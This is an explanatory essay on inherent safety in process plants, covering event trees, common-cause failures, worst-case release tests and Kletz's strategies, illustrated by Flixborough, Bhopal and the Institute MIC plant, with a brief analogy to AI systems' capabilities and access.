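# Designing systems simple and safe enough to analyse: inherent safety, Perrow's complexity and coupling, and what carries over to AI

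## What makes a system possible to analyse

In safety analysis, engineers work out in advance how a hazardous system could fail, how often, and with what result. The field developed around plants that hold enough toxic material or stored energy to kill people off site, chiefly chemical works and nuclear power stations. Some of these plants can be analysed with confidence because their designers kept little on site that could do harm, left few ways for one part to disrupt another, or chose a process whose physics stops disturbances. For other plants, competent people still doubt the analysis, however long and detailed it is. The same difference matters for AI systems, where a model's capabilities and the access its operators give it are roughly equivalent to a plant's hazardous material.

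### Hazard and risk

Everyday speech treats "hazard" and "risk" as one word, and engineers do not. Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, adopts the chemical industry's definition of a hazard as a physical or chemical characteristic with the potential to cause harm: the toxicity of chlorine gas, say, or the energy in a cylinder of compressed air. A hazard belongs to the material or to the conditions of its use, so nobody can get rid of it without changing one or the other. Risk adds how likely the harm is and how severe. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, explain the difference with the ocean, which is a hazard to everyone. Whoever crosses it in a rowboat runs a great risk, and a passenger on the *Queen Elizabeth* runs a small one. They put this as an informal equation:

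risk = hazard / safeguards

Kaplan and Garrick's "On the Quantitative Definition of Risk" (1981) expresses risk as hazard divided by safeguards, and concludes that more safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero. Designers can also reduce the hazard itself, and a hazard that has been removed needs no safeguards.

### Listing what can go wrong

According to Kaplan and Garrick, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each possible accident is one line in a table, with a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and the damage *x*. The risk is the set of all these triplets (*s*, *p*, *x*), and the hazard is the same set without the probabilities. They object to defining risk as "probability times consequence", a common shorthand, because it rates a rare catastrophe the same as a frequent nuisance.

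To fill the table, engineers start from initiating events, the disturbances that would lead to serious damage unless something or someone intervened. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guide *Defining initiating events for purposes of probabilistic safety assessment* (1993), the idea entered nuclear engineering with the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) produced in 1975. The event tree dates from the same study. According to the NRC glossary entry *Event tree*, the tree begins with one initiating event and branches at each safety system, depending on whether that system works or fails, until every branch ends in safe recovery or damage to the reactor core.

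A small tree shows the method. A chemical plant has a tank of ammonia, which it keeps cold so that the ammonia stays liquid. Once in ten years, let us say, the level gauge sticks during a delivery and the filling runs on past the mark. A high-level switch should then close the feed valve and stop the pump, and it fails one time in a hundred. When it fails, an alarm should bring an operator to stop the pump by hand, and the operator fails one time in ten. (All these figures are illustrative.)

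| Switch | Operator | Outcome | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | not needed | filling stops | 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 |
| fails | stops the pump | filling stops | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.0009 |
| fails | fails | tank overflows | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 |

The tank overflows once in ten thousand years. The analyst can then attach a consequence to that last branch, such as the number of people downwind, and compare the resulting risk figure with others.

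The figure depends on the multiplication in the last row, which assumes that the operator's failure is independent of the switch's. Suppose the alarm takes its signal from the same sensor as the switch, and a dead sensor is what makes the switch fail. Then whenever the switch fails, the alarm fails too, and the operator hears nothing. The frequency becomes 0.1 × 0.01, or once in a thousand years, which is ten times the original figure, but the tree on paper looks the same.

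It also depends on the list of initiating events being complete. For example, once in a hundred years the instruments might lose their power supply during a delivery. The gauge, the switch and the alarm would all fail together while the pump, on another circuit, kept running. If the analysts didn't think of this event, they would have no tree for it. According to IAEA, their answer would then be too low by the frequency of the missing event times the chance that the safeguards fail once it has occurred. Here that chance is practically one, so the error would be 0.01 a year, a hundred times the figure in the table. If the analysts had instead overlooked a second gauge that sticks as often as the first but doesn't affect the switch or the alarm, the true figure would be only double the one in the table.

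So the most worrying omissions are events that both start an accident and disable the protection against it. The guide calls them common cause initiators and gives loss of instrument air and loss of direct-current power as examples. They tend to be specific to a single plant, and in several cases analysts found them only while working on another part of the study.

### The list that nobody can finish

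The early record is not very reassuring. The 1975 study sorted the operating disturbances of boiling-water reactors into 20 categories and those of pressurised-water reactors into 23. Three years later the Electric Power Research Institute, the American utilities' research body, reviewed the operating records and used 37 and 41 categories. Some of the increase may come from finer sorting rather than newly discovered disturbances. The IAEA also points out that most full studies now start from more than 40 events and merge them into broad groups, which makes the result less sensitive to any single omission. This seems right for a missing event that resembles others in its group, but grouping helps much less with the dead power supply.

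Kaplan and Garrick (1981) consider the objection that a finite analysis cannot list every possible scenario, and that the worrying scenarios are the ones nobody thought of. They accept this but reject the conclusion that society should not build reactors, because the analysis of any alternative would have the same gap. They propose adding an "other" line to the table for all unlisted scenarios. The analyst must then estimate that line's probability, using at least the evidence that none of those scenarios has happened yet. This makes the table logically complete, but a few decades without an accident are weak evidence about an event that might occur once in ten thousand years.

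Garrick was still concerned about incompleteness decades later. In his keynote speech *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, Garrick (2018) called it the most prominent criticism of his field. He thinks much of it is a choice, since analysts know how to do fuller studies but don't do them because regulations don't require it. His example is Unit 1 at Fukushima, which lost its means of removing heat in 2011 because people had not fully understood how its valve logic would behave in a damaged plant.

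That diagnosis fits some gaps better than others. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the NRC, separates the omissions that analysts know about from those they do not. For a known omission, such as earthquakes at a plant with no earthquake study, the analyst can make a deliberately pessimistic estimate and show that the omission hardly matters. Nobody can do this for an omission nobody has noticed, so the NRC uses other means there, such as safety margins. More diligence of the kind Garrick asks for would certainly reduce the known omissions, but its effect on the unnoticed ones is hard to judge because nobody knows what they are.

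### One tank, four kinds of protection

Engineers sort protective measures by what each one relies on. Hendershot gives four kinds, and all of them could apply to the ammonia tank.

Inherent protection changes what is in the tank. If the plant neutralises acid with ammonia, it may be able to use a 28 per cent solution in water instead of the pure (anhydrous) form. Hendershot reports that in one such application the change cut the distance a dangerous cloud could travel downwind by a factor of up to ten, depending on the weather and the leak.

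Passive protection leaves the pure ammonia where it is and surrounds the tank with a dike, a low wall that holds a spill in a small pool. The wall works by standing there. Active protection is the high-level switch, which has to sense the rising liquid and move a valve. Procedural protection is an instruction to the operator to watch each delivery and stop the pump at a certain mark. The instruction works only if the operator is present, remembers the rule and acts on it.

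Hendershot says this is usually, though not always, the order of reliability as well. The categories are not sharply divided. Writing again in the engineers' magazine CEP (2012), he describes a reactor vessel strong enough to contain a runaway reaction, which some would call inherently safer and others passive, and adds that the label does not matter so long as the design is appropriate. That is sensible advice for a plant manager, but the distinction is useful to an analyst, because a vessel can have a bad weld and a wall can crack, and either failure needs a line in the table. Dilute ammonia has no comparable way of becoming pure ammonia. On that reasoning, the strong vessel counts as passive.

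Hardly any real plant can rely on inherent safety or added safety devices alone. Petrol is useful because it burns, so no refinery can remove that hazard from its product. A change that reduces one hazard may also introduce another. For example, supercritical carbon dioxide can replace a flammable, toxic solvent, but only at high pressure. Added safety devices can also introduce hazards. Early car air bags sometimes killed or seriously injured small passengers in mild collisions that would not otherwise have hurt them badly. Hendershot uses the case to remind designers that a safety feature is itself a change to the system, and that they should look for the hazards it brings.

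### Assume that every safeguard has failed

An analyst can avoid much of the difficulty with lists by assuming that every safeguard has failed, without asking how, and then asking what the worst possible outcome is. For the ammonia tank, this means that the switch, the alarm, the operator and the dike have all failed and the tank's entire contents have spilled. If the tank is large and the ammonia pure, the worst case is a toxic cloud moving towards people downwind. If the tank is small and holds the dilute solution, it may be a spill that workers must get away from but that has no noticeable effect on the town. Hendershot describes the ideal in the same terms, as having so little hazardous material that losing all of it would do no significant damage.

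In the notation of triplets, the test sets an upper limit on *x*, the consequence, for every line in the table, including the line labelled "other", whose probability nobody knows. If that limit is tolerable, an incomplete list of scenarios does little harm. Even if the frequencies are too low by a factor of a hundred, as they were for the tank, the plant only has tolerable accidents more often than its engineers predicted. If the limit is intolerable, the plant's safety depends on the probabilities, and so on whether the list is complete.

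American law contains a softer version. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires a plant that holds enough of certain dangerous substances to calculate a worst-case release. According to EPA's *Worst-case release scenarios with gases liquified by refrigeration*, the owner assumes that the full contents of the vessel spill at once into a pool if the substance is a toxic liquid, or escape over ten minutes if it is normally a gas. Cold liquid ammonia can fall under either rule, depending on how well a dike or similar structure contains it. The worst-case calculation may not count safety devices that have to act, such as a scrubber that catches escaping chlorine. According to EPA's *Active mitigation systems (e.g., scrubbers) and alternative release scenarios*, a wastewater plant with such a scrubber may count it only in a second, milder scenario.

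The legal test, however, makes several assumptions. It assumes that the dike holds, and EPA does not require the owner to add together the contents of two tanks separated by a closed valve. EPA's *Administrative controls considered when determining worst-case release quantity* explains that the quantity in a vessel takes account of administrative limits on how full it may be, which means trusting a procedural safeguard. These assumptions may be reasonable for planning an emergency response, but any of them could prove false in an accident, so a plant that passes the legal test has not necessarily passed the strict one.

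Even the strict test depends on a list of hazards. An engineer who asks only about toxicity may miss the pressure hazard that came with the replacement solvent, so the engineer has to repeat the question for every hazard on the site. But listing what a plant contains is much easier than foreseeing every way its contents might escape.

### Less harm, and a better-founded analysis

A design change can make accidents less harmful without making the analysis more trustworthy, or the reverse, though people who praise simple and safe designs often treat the two benefits as one. Halving the contents of the tank makes every spill smaller, but the frequency of spills remains just as doubtful, and half of a lethal quantity may still be lethal. Giving the alarm its own sensor makes the multiplication in the event tree much easier to defend but leaves the worst case unchanged. The plant gets both benefits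 from one change only when the quantity falls far enough to pass the test.

Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, uses "risk" as decision theory does, for cases where the probabilities are known, and "uncertainty" for cases where the probabilities, or even the possible outcomes, are unknown. He argues that good engineering practice reduces both, but that probability calculations capture only risk. In his example, a future builder claims a ship is unsinkable, and the calculated chance of sinking is so small that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life saved. Hansson would still fit the lifeboats, because the calculation may be wrong, and no calculation can readily correct for the possibility of its own error. The *Titanic*, whose watertight compartments people trusted in much the same way, carried lifeboats for about half of those on board. *Principles of engineering safety*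 (Möller and Hansson, 2008) reviewed 24 principles from the safety literature, including inherently safe design, and found that distinguishing risk from uncertainty makes important aspects of them easier to understand.

Lifeboats protect passengers if the analysis of the ship's safety is wrong. Engineers call the systematic layering of such protections defence in depth. Each added layer can fail or interfere with the layers around it, so the analyst has to cover it too. Inherent safety instead removes the hazard, which leaves less to analyse.

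### Three traditions

Three bodies of work, each with its own vocabulary, offer ways of living with a list that nobody can finish.

In 1977 Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, gave a lecture titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". He asked whether plants really needed such large stocks of flammable and toxic material, and whether they had to run at such high temperatures or pressures. In a passage reprinted in CEP, he says he does not want to ban large stocks, only to have designers make a low inventory one of their aims. Until then, they had usually accepted whatever quantity the design required. Edwards (2022), in *Words from the Wise*, calls Bhopal the most infamous breach of the principle. The plant stored a large quantity of a dangerous intermediate chemical without needing to, many people lived too close, and the release killed many thousands. Kletz's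 answer to an unfinished list of hazards is to limit how much harm an accident can do, by strategies such as minimising the amount of hazardous material or substituting something safer.

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist who studied organisations, wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island. He argued that when parts can affect one another in hidden ways and there is little slack between them, small failures will occasionally combine into an accident that nobody foresaw. The switch and the alarm that share one sensor are a small example. Perrow's concern is that in some systems the list is far longer than any analyst can write down.

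A nuclear core goes on producing heat after the chain reaction has stopped, so it still needs cooling. Conventional plants do this with pumps, valves and emergency power, each of which needs its own branch in the event tree. Passive-safety designs try to rely on gravity and natural convection for cooling, and on a core whose reaction weakens as it heats up. Many different initiating events then trigger the same physical response, and the analyst need not foresee each one. This approach depends on the physics behaving as the designers expect, and Drouin and colleagues cite gravity-driven passive systems in new reactors as an example of a phenomenon that analysts do not yet completely understand.

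## Removing, shrinking or replacing the hazard

Kletz gave his 1977 lecture three years after an explosion wrecked a chemical works at Flixborough, England, and seven years before a gas leak at Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Staff at both plants made bad mistakes, but Kletz was more interested in why the sites held so much dangerous material.

### Flixborough, 1974

The Flixborough works made ingredients for nylon by blowing air through cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. *How to Make Process Plants Inherently Safer* (Edwards, 2014) describes how the liquid flowed through six large reactors in a row, each slightly lower than the last, at 155 °C and ten times atmospheric pressure. When the fifth reactor leaked, staff removed it and joined the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe. No chartered engineer had designed the pipe, nobody had pressure-tested it properly, and the only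 drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. The pipe's bellows gave way, and about 40 tons of hot cyclohexane escaped as vapour and exploded. The explosion killed 28 people and would have killed many more if it had not happened on a Saturday.

The temporary pipe caused the accident, but the accident was so large because of how the process worked. Each pass through the reactors converted only 6 per cent of the cyclohexane, so nearly 17 tonnes had to go through for every tonne converted, and nearly 16 of those went back to the beginning. Kletz, in *Inherently Safer Plants* (1991), calls these "free rides" and says such processes are inefficient as well as hazardous. The pressure also kept the cyclohexane liquid far above its normal boiling point, so whatever leaked turned at once to vapour and spray.

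Murphy and Ackroyd (2024), in *Application of Inherent Safety Principles to Plant Design*, agree that the badly engineered pipe was the principal cause, but add that a smaller stock, a cooler liquid or a more distant control room would have made the consequences much less severe. A strict rule about temporary pipes would have prevented this accident, but a smaller stock would also have limited the harm from accidents with different causes. Edwards describes a newer process that oxidises cyclohexane as a gas and holds far less of it at high temperature and pressure.

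### Bhopal, 1984

The Flixborough plant needed its cyclohexane for the process it used. The Bhopal plant had much less reason to keep the material that escaped, methyl isocyanate (MIC), a volatile and very toxic liquid. The plant made MIC as an intermediate in pesticide production, but was not making any at the time of the accident.

The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) describes how the Bhopal accident unfolded. Water got into a storage tank and reacted with the MIC, producing heat. Refrigeration should have kept the tank at 0 °C or below and slowed the reaction, but the plant had moved the refrigeration to another area. As the tank warmed, the MIC also began to react with itself, and shortly after midnight a safety valve opened. The scrubber that should have neutralised the vapour was off, and the flare tower that should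 have burned it was out of service because of a corroded pipe. The last defence, a water curtain, was corroded and too small for such a release. More than 40 tons of MIC drifted into the poor districts around the plant, and close to 3,800 people reportedly died immediately.

This tank was well protected on paper. Three safeguards that each fail one time in 10,000 would, if independent, fail together one time in a trillion. The committee notes that at Bhopal the same management had neglected one layer after another, so the layers failed together, much as the ammonia tank's switch and alarm did because they shared a sensor.

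Kletz concluded that MIC was one of many materials that companies stored for convenience, though doing so was not essential. After Bhopal, he reports, many companies drastically cut their stocks of MIC and other hazardous intermediates. DuPont's plant at La Porte, Texas, had bought MIC from the Union Carbide plant at Institute, West Virginia. In 1985, when transport restrictions followed the disaster, DuPont began making its own by oxidising a less dangerous chemical at very high temperature. The MIC gas went almost immediately into the next reaction, so the process held only a few pounds at any one time.

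### The designer's options

Kletz sorted such changes into a handful of strategies. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), which the American Institute of Chemical Engineers set up after Bhopal, sorted them under four headings, which Hendershot gives in CEP. The two lists overlap, but the CCPS heading "moderate" covers two of Kletz's strategies.

| The designer's question | Kletz | CCPS | A change of this kind |
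|---|---|---|---|
| Could something less hazardous do the job? | Substitution | Substitute | Making acrylonitrile, used in plastics, from propylene, ammonia and oxygen instead of acetylene and hydrogen cyanide |
| Could the plant hold less of it? | Intensification | Minimise | DuPont's MIC, which the process uses up as it forms |
| Could it be in a milder form, or at milder conditions? | Attenuation | Moderate | Ammonia dissolved in water |
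| Could the process itself limit an upset? | Limitation of effects | Moderate | Carbon dioxide instead of sulphuric acid for treating drinking water |
| Could the plant do without this part or step? | Elimination of equipment or operations | Simplify | Two valves on one floor instead of two floors, so that one person can work both |

Designers do well to consider **substitution** first, because it can remove a hazard altogether. It can apply to other materials in a process as well as the main ingredients. Kletz describes a process that purifies helium by passing it over very cold carbon. If the helium contains too much oxygen, the carbon takes up the oxygen and the mixture can explode. Silica gel purifies the helium less efficiently, but it does not burn, so the explosion cannot happen. Murphy and Ackroyd describe a missed substitution at the Napp Technologies plant in New Jersey. In 1995,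 workers there were blending a mixture that was unstable in contact with water, in a machine that used water for cooling and on a seal. The resulting explosion killed five employees. An inert oil on the seal would have been inherently safer.

According to Kletz, **intensification** offers the most in reactors, because many reactions are slow and usually run in large pots that hold the material while it reacts. Better mixing sometimes speeds up the reaction. Where it cannot, a long thin tube may replace the pot. In theory, a pipe with a 5-centimetre bore can carry 20,000 tonnes a year. If the tube breaks, its bore limits the rate of the leak, and closing a valve stops it. Smaller equipment also tends to be cheaper.

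Even so, companies have been slow to adopt it. Kletz's example is Higee, a compact rotating machine that does the work of a distillation column. It can halve the cost of the distillation equipment, but that equipment is a small part of a project's total cost, and managers did not want to risk a delay for so small a saving. They also doubted the reliability of rotating machinery.

**Attenuation** changes the state of the material, as dilution did for the ammonia tank. According to Edwards, pure ammonia at 21 °C has a vapour pressure of 8.8 atmospheres, so a plant must keep it in a pressure vessel, and a leak quickly becomes a toxic cloud. The pressure of ammonia over a 19 per cent solution in water is well below one atmosphere, so a spill does not boil. Kletz's followers and CCPS also count refrigeration as attenuation, since cold liquid gives off less vapour. That classification looks too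 generous after Bhopal, because a cold tank stays cold only while a machine runs, which makes refrigeration an active safeguard.

**Limitation of effects** means choosing reaction conditions or an energy supply that limit how far an upset can go. A waterworks that doses its water with sulphuric acid can add too much, but one that uses carbon dioxide cannot, because the excess will not dissolve. (Kletz lists this switch as a substitution, which it also is.) The T2 Laboratories plant in Florida had no such limit. In 2007 a reaction there ran out of control and set off a second one, which in later tests raised the pressure by some 2,200 bar a minute. The reactor normally ran at about 3.5 bar, but its relief disc was set to burst at about 28 bar, by which point nothing could stop the reaction. The vessel burst within seconds, and four people died. A strong vessel makes a plant safer only if it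 can withstand the whole reaction. Murphy and Ackroyd argue that a vessel that had relieved, or even failed, at a lower pressure would have released less energy.

**Simplification** removes equipment that can fail and steps that people can get wrong. Engineers from the consultancy AcuTech describe in CEP (2023) a plant that found key relief valves installed backwards after maintenance. The mistake was possible because the inlet and outlet flanges were identical, so the plant changed them to make the valves fit only one way round. Simplification also reduces the number of ways parts can disturb one another, which is Perrow's concern.

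### What a tenfold cut does

It is tempting to think that a tenth of the stock means a tenth of the harm. For explosions this is too optimistic. A blast spreads its energy through a volume of air, and volume grows with the cube of distance. So the distance *R* at which a blast does a given degree of damage grows only with the cube root of the explosive mass *W*:

R = k × W^(1/3)

Here *k* depends on the explosive and on the degree of damage. Vapour clouds behave less predictably than solid explosives, so for a plant like Flixborough the rule is only a rough guide. Suppose that 40 tonnes would wreck houses up to 1,000 metres away. (The distances are illustrative.)

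| Mass that explodes | Damage radius | Damaged area |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tonnes | 1,000 m | 3.1 km² |
| 4 tonnes | 464 m | 0.68 km² |
| 0.4 tonnes | 215 m | 0.15 km² |
| 0.04 tonnes | 100 m | 0.03 km² |

A tenfold cut in the mass reduces the radius to 46 per cent and the area to 22 per cent. If people live evenly spread around the plant, about a fifth as many are in danger. Shrinking the radius tenfold requires cutting the plant's stock to a thousandth of the original.

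The effect on the analysis can be much larger or much smaller, depending on where people are. Suppose the nearest village is 600 metres away. By the same formula, an explosion wrecks houses there only if it involves at least 40 × 0.6³ = 8.6 tonnes. With 40 tonnes on site, the analysts must find every sequence of events that could release that much and estimate how often each would happen. With 4 tonnes on site, no sequence could release that much, including any the analysts failed to think of. The National Research Council committee describes this benefit when it says that inherently safer design can put an absolute upper bound on a release beyond the fence.

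Cutting the inventory from 40 tonnes to 4 does little to protect the operators if their control room stands 150 metres from the reactors and is no stronger than a house. An explosion of 135 kilograms is enough to wreck it, and a plant with 4 tonnes can have such an explosion in nearly as many ways as a plant with 40. Moving the control room would help the operators more than the tenfold cut did.

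All this assumes that the plant holds only 4 tonnes in total. The size of an accident depends on how much can escape together, and if the designer keeps the 40 tonnes but divides them among ten vessels standing side by side, one explosion may burst the next vessel. Ten vessels also have ten sets of valves and pipes that can leak.

### Where the hazard goes

Removing a hazard from one place may move it to another. The definition CCPS wrote for the US Department of Homeland Security in 2010 therefore treats a technology as inherently safer only in comparison with another. The comparison must specify the hazards, their location and the people they might harm.

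Reducing a hazard at one site can increase risk elsewhere, and transport is the standard example. A plant that wants a smaller storage tank may have to take deliveries by truck instead of rail. A rail tank car holds about ten times as much as a truck, so the same production needs about ten times as many journeys, now by road. The worst possible release is smaller both at the plant and in transit. But a truck can crash anywhere along its route, with no leak detectors nearby, and the fire crew that arrives may know little about the chemical. Whether the change is an improvement therefore depends on the route. Similarly, according to CEP, replacing chlorine with bleach at a waterworks reduces the risk there but may increase it at the factory that makes the bleach, which needs more chlorine.

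Intensification has drawbacks. To keep the same output, a smaller reactor has to run the reaction faster, and the obvious ways to do that are more heat and more pressure. DuPont's process holds almost no MIC but needs very high temperatures to make it. Kletz concedes that Higee has more moving parts than the column it replaces, but he thinks it is significantly safer on balance.

A substitute solvent that is safe for workers to breathe may be flammable. Murphy and Ackroyd point out that a low boiling point helps against a runaway reaction, because boiling carries heat away, but also means the solvent gives off more vapour, which can catch fire.

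After every change, the designer has to ask again what is the worst that could happen, both at the plant and at the places that supply it or take its waste.

### Methyl isocyanate at Institute, West Virginia

Most of these problems came up at the plant in Institute that had supplied DuPont. Union Carbide made MIC there from 1966, and the plant later passed to Rhône-Poulenc and eventually to Bayer CropScience. By 2008 it was the only American plant that still stored MIC in large quantities. It stood next to a university with more than 3,000 students.

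The plant had once made its main pesticide, carbaryl, without MIC, but that process was corrosive, gave a lower yield and produced a great deal of waste. In 1978, when new American laws on clean air and water were pressing companies to pollute less, Union Carbide changed to a process that used MIC. The change reduced the wastewater going into the river but put the town in greater danger. The National Research Council committee treats this as an example of how reducing one exposure can increase another.

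The plant stored MIC to cover the difference between production and use, since its units ran on different schedules. The MIC unit worked best when it ran continuously. Some pesticide units ran all year, others for four or five months, and the carbaryl reactor stopped for three days after every twelve days of operation to clear out solids. According to National Research Council figures, the plant's daily use of MIC ranged from 5,000 to 100,000 pounds over the years.

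The stock of MIC shrank from a peak of 1 million pounds (about 450 tonnes) to 200,000 pounds (about 90 tonnes). But annual production fell over roughly the same period from over 40 million pounds to about 10 million, so the stock went from about nine days' production to about seven. Most of the reduction came from making less MIC, and only a little from a process that needed less storage.

The owners did look at alternatives. Bayer told the committee that it knew of 29 ways to make MIC, and that four had been studied closely. The main difficulties were these:

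- DuPont's process made gas that was less pure, and Institute's units needed liquid. Impurities in the MIC could make another pesticide, aldicarb, clump and form toxic dust, which would endanger the farmers who used it. Purifying the gas meant condensing and storing it, which would have given back part of the benefit.
- A process based on cyanate produced about 1.5 kilograms of solid waste for every kilogram of MIC, and at Institute's scale it would have needed a great many reactors, each of which could leak.
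- Two other processes avoided phosgene, the poison gas that went into Institute's MIC, but produced phenol, another hazardous chemical.
- Around 1990 Rhône-Poulenc considered giving each of four pesticide lines its own small MIC generator. There would have been less MIC in each place, and four times as many places for an accident. The company decided against it.

Keeping less MIC in the existing plant also had a drawback. The units would have had to stop and start more often, and plants are most likely to have accidents while starting up or shutting down.

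On 28 August 2008 a unit at Institute exploded during start-up, killing two workers. The unit contained no MIC, but the National Research Council recounts that debris struck the shield around an MIC tank about 70 feet away. The tank normally held some 37,000 pounds. The US Chemical Safety Board found that debris on a slightly different path could have broken a vent pipe and released the MIC. By the definitions of Hendershot and others, the shield was a passive safeguard, and it worked partly because of where the debris happened to fly. Murphy and Ackroyd nevertheless credit inherent safety with preventing a catastrophe, since the designers had foreseen an explosion nearby and shielded the tank. The tank was there only because two pesticide units stood far from the MIC unit, and operators pumped the next day's supply across the site every night. Removing the tank was the inherently safer change,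 and Bayer decided on it in 2009, when it announced that it would close that part of the plant.

Bayer also planned to cut the maximum stock by 80 per cent, to 40,000 pounds (18 tonnes), and to keep it all underground, as part of a $25 million programme. This was an improvement, but it would not have passed the test of assuming that every safeguard has failed. Eighteen tonnes is nearly half of what escaped at Bhopal. In the 1990s Rhône-Poulenc had calculated that losing its largest tank, with 253,600 pounds of MIC, would produce a cloud exceeding 5 parts per million up to 9 miles away. An hour's exposure at that level can be life-threatening. The cloud would exceed 0.5 parts per million, enough to cause serious or lasting harm, up to 28 miles away. If the concentration at any spot is proportional to the amount released, as in simple models of how gas spreads, 40,000 pounds would still do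 serious harm about 11 miles away and threaten lives for three or four miles. This estimate is rough, but the university next door would be safe only if it were wrong by a very large factor.

The safety case therefore still rested on how likely a release was. Residents went to court in 2011 to stop Bayer from restarting production, and Professor Mannan, an expert both sides accepted, reported that the probabilistic risk was "very low". He based this on his assessment of the plant and on two release scenarios, a small leak in a condenser tube and deliberate sabotage. He may well have been right, but two scenarios were few for a plant where a bad start-up in a neighbouring unit had nearly caused a different kind of release. Four days after his report, Bayer said that the delays had made it miss the growing season and that it would not make MIC at Institute again. It had already agreed to give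 up aldicarb. DuPont's neighbours in Texas, by contrast, had accepted MIC production at La Porte. The committee credits DuPont's good relations with them, though it must have helped that the plant held only a few pounds of MIC.

The committee found that no alternative was better than the others in every respect. National Research Council members also noted that Bayer and the earlier owners had assessed safety many times but had never systematically asked whether they could substitute, minimise, moderate or simplify, and that most of their decisions added protection to the existing process. The first finding therefore deserves some caution. The committee worked largely from the companies' own papers, some of them undated handwritten notes, and did not fully review other processes after Bayer gave up MIC. It showed that the alternatives had drawbacks, but not that a determined search in, say,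 1978 would have found nothing better.

### Scoring one process against another

Comparisons like this are hard to make by eye, and since the 1990s researchers have proposed indices that score each process with a single number. Edwards (a different Edwards) and Lawrence at Loughborough University developed one of the first and used it to compare routes to methyl methacrylate, the raw material of acrylic glass. The Finnish researcher Anna-Mari Heikkilä later developed a fuller one, the Inherent Safety Index.

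Heikkilä's index assigns penalty points to a process for the properties of its chemicals, such as toxicity, flammability and the heat of the reaction, and for features of the plant, such as inventory, temperature and pressure. The engineer looks up the points for each property in a table of bands and adds them up. The process with the lowest total counts as the safest. The maximum is six points for toxicity, five for inventory, and four each for flammability and pressure. Here are two imaginary processes, scored on these four properties alone.

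| | Process A: toxic solvent that does not burn | Process B: flammable solvent of low toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (0–6) | 5 | 2 |
| Flammability (0–4) | 0 | 4 |
| Inventory (0–5) | 2 | 2 |
| Pressure (0–4) | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 9 |
| Total if toxicity counts double | 12 | 11 |

Process A wins on the ordinary total. Someone who lives downwind and fears a toxic cloud more than a fire inside the fence might count toxicity double, and then B wins. The ranking depends on how bad you think a poisoning is compared with a fire, and whoever set the maximum scores made that judgement for every later user.

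The National Research Council's main complaint about such indices is that their penalty factors often have no clear origin or justification, and users cannot easily adjust them. The committee imagines an owner who would accept a small risk of a spill that harms the neighbours if the alternative were a much higher risk of a fire that ruins the plant. The neighbours might refuse, and the employees, who want to keep their jobs, might be somewhere in between. Older industrial indices have the more basic fault of leaving out some hazards. Dow's Fire and Explosion Index, for example, covers only fire and explosion, so an engineer who relied on it alone would learn nothing about the toxicity of MIC.

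Adding points together also hides the most useful fact about a small stock, which is that all of it could escape without a disaster. On a scale like Heikkilä's, a plant holding a few pounds of MIC gets the same toxicity score as one holding many tons, where a full release would be a disaster, and the two differ only by the few points for inventory. An index is a reasonable way to narrow down a long list of candidate processes early on, but it cannot replace asking what would happen if the whole stock escaped.

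The committee suggested borrowing multi-attribute utility theory from the decision sciences. Each party scores the outcomes it cares about, such as injuries, cost and wastewater, and states how much weight it gives to each. CCPS had recommended such methods as early as 1995, but chemical companies had hardly used them, partly because managers did not know about them and partly because they feared the methods would be too simplistic or expensive. Stating the weights might have shown Bayer and the residents of Institute exactly what they disagreed about, though it would not have settled whose weights should prevail.

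## Choosing the safer process before the design is fixed

Union Carbide chose in 1978 to make its main pesticide from MIC, and that choice left the town of Institute living next to the chemical for about thirty years. Later owners looked at other processes and found each one expensive or awkward, partly because the site already had a working plant. Before building a plant, a company can drop a dangerous process at the cost of some laboratory work.

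### What the designers can still change

Refineries make alkylate, a high-octane ingredient of petrol, by joining small hydrocarbon molecules together with the help of a catalyst. Many use hydrofluoric acid, which works well but evaporates easily and is very poisonous to breathe. At each stage of a project to build an alkylate plant, the designers have fewer choices left, and changing a decision costs more.

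| Stage | Still open | Cost of a change | What a review should ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | The chemistry, including the catalyst | Months of laboratory work | Does any route avoid the most toxic material? |
| Route selection | Which known process to build | The difference in price between two plants | If everything escaped, whom would each route reach, including along the delivery roads? |
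| Flowsheet | Quantities, temperatures, pressures, storage | New calculations and some delay | Why does each vessel hold as much as it does? |
| Detailed design | Layout, pipes, valves, instruments | Redrawing, reordering, a longer delay | Which parts could the plant do without? Which single failure would disable several safeguards? |
| Operation | Stocks, procedures, added safeguards | Lost production, and perhaps a new unit | Does the reason for the original choice still hold? |

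Switching to a safer process becomes much more expensive between route selection and operation. Suppose, for illustration, that a refinery unit using hydrofluoric acid costs $200 million and one using a safer catalyst costs $230 million. Choosing the safer unit before construction adds $30 million, but replacing the acid unit once it is built costs the full $230 million, plus the value of the petrol the refinery cannot make during the change.

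Engineers know least about a process when they are freest to change it. A chemist who has made a few grams of product has not yet seen what the process does to steel over five years, or which impurities build up when the plant recycles its solvent. A route that looks safe on paper may turn out to make a hazardous by-product, and by the time the engineers find out, they have ordered the equipment.

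The usual safety reviews also come late. In a hazard and operability study, or hazop, a team goes through the piping diagram line by line and asks what would happen if the flow stopped, reversed or ran too hot, so the study cannot start until the diagram exists. Similarly, engineers cannot draw an event tree until they have chosen the switches and pumps where it branches.

The worst-case question takes much less information to answer. For each route, the team has to know what the materials are, how poisonous or flammable they are, and roughly how much the plant would hold. The quantity in a reactor is about the flow multiplied by the time the material spends there. At 10 tonnes an hour, a reaction that takes half an hour needs about 5 tonnes in the reactor, and one that takes three minutes needs half a tonne. If the chemist's three-minute estimate is too low by a factor of three, the reactor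 would hold 1.5 tonnes, which is still far less than 5. If the danger is an explosion, the error matters less, because under the cube-root rule three times the mass gives a damage radius only 44 per cent larger.

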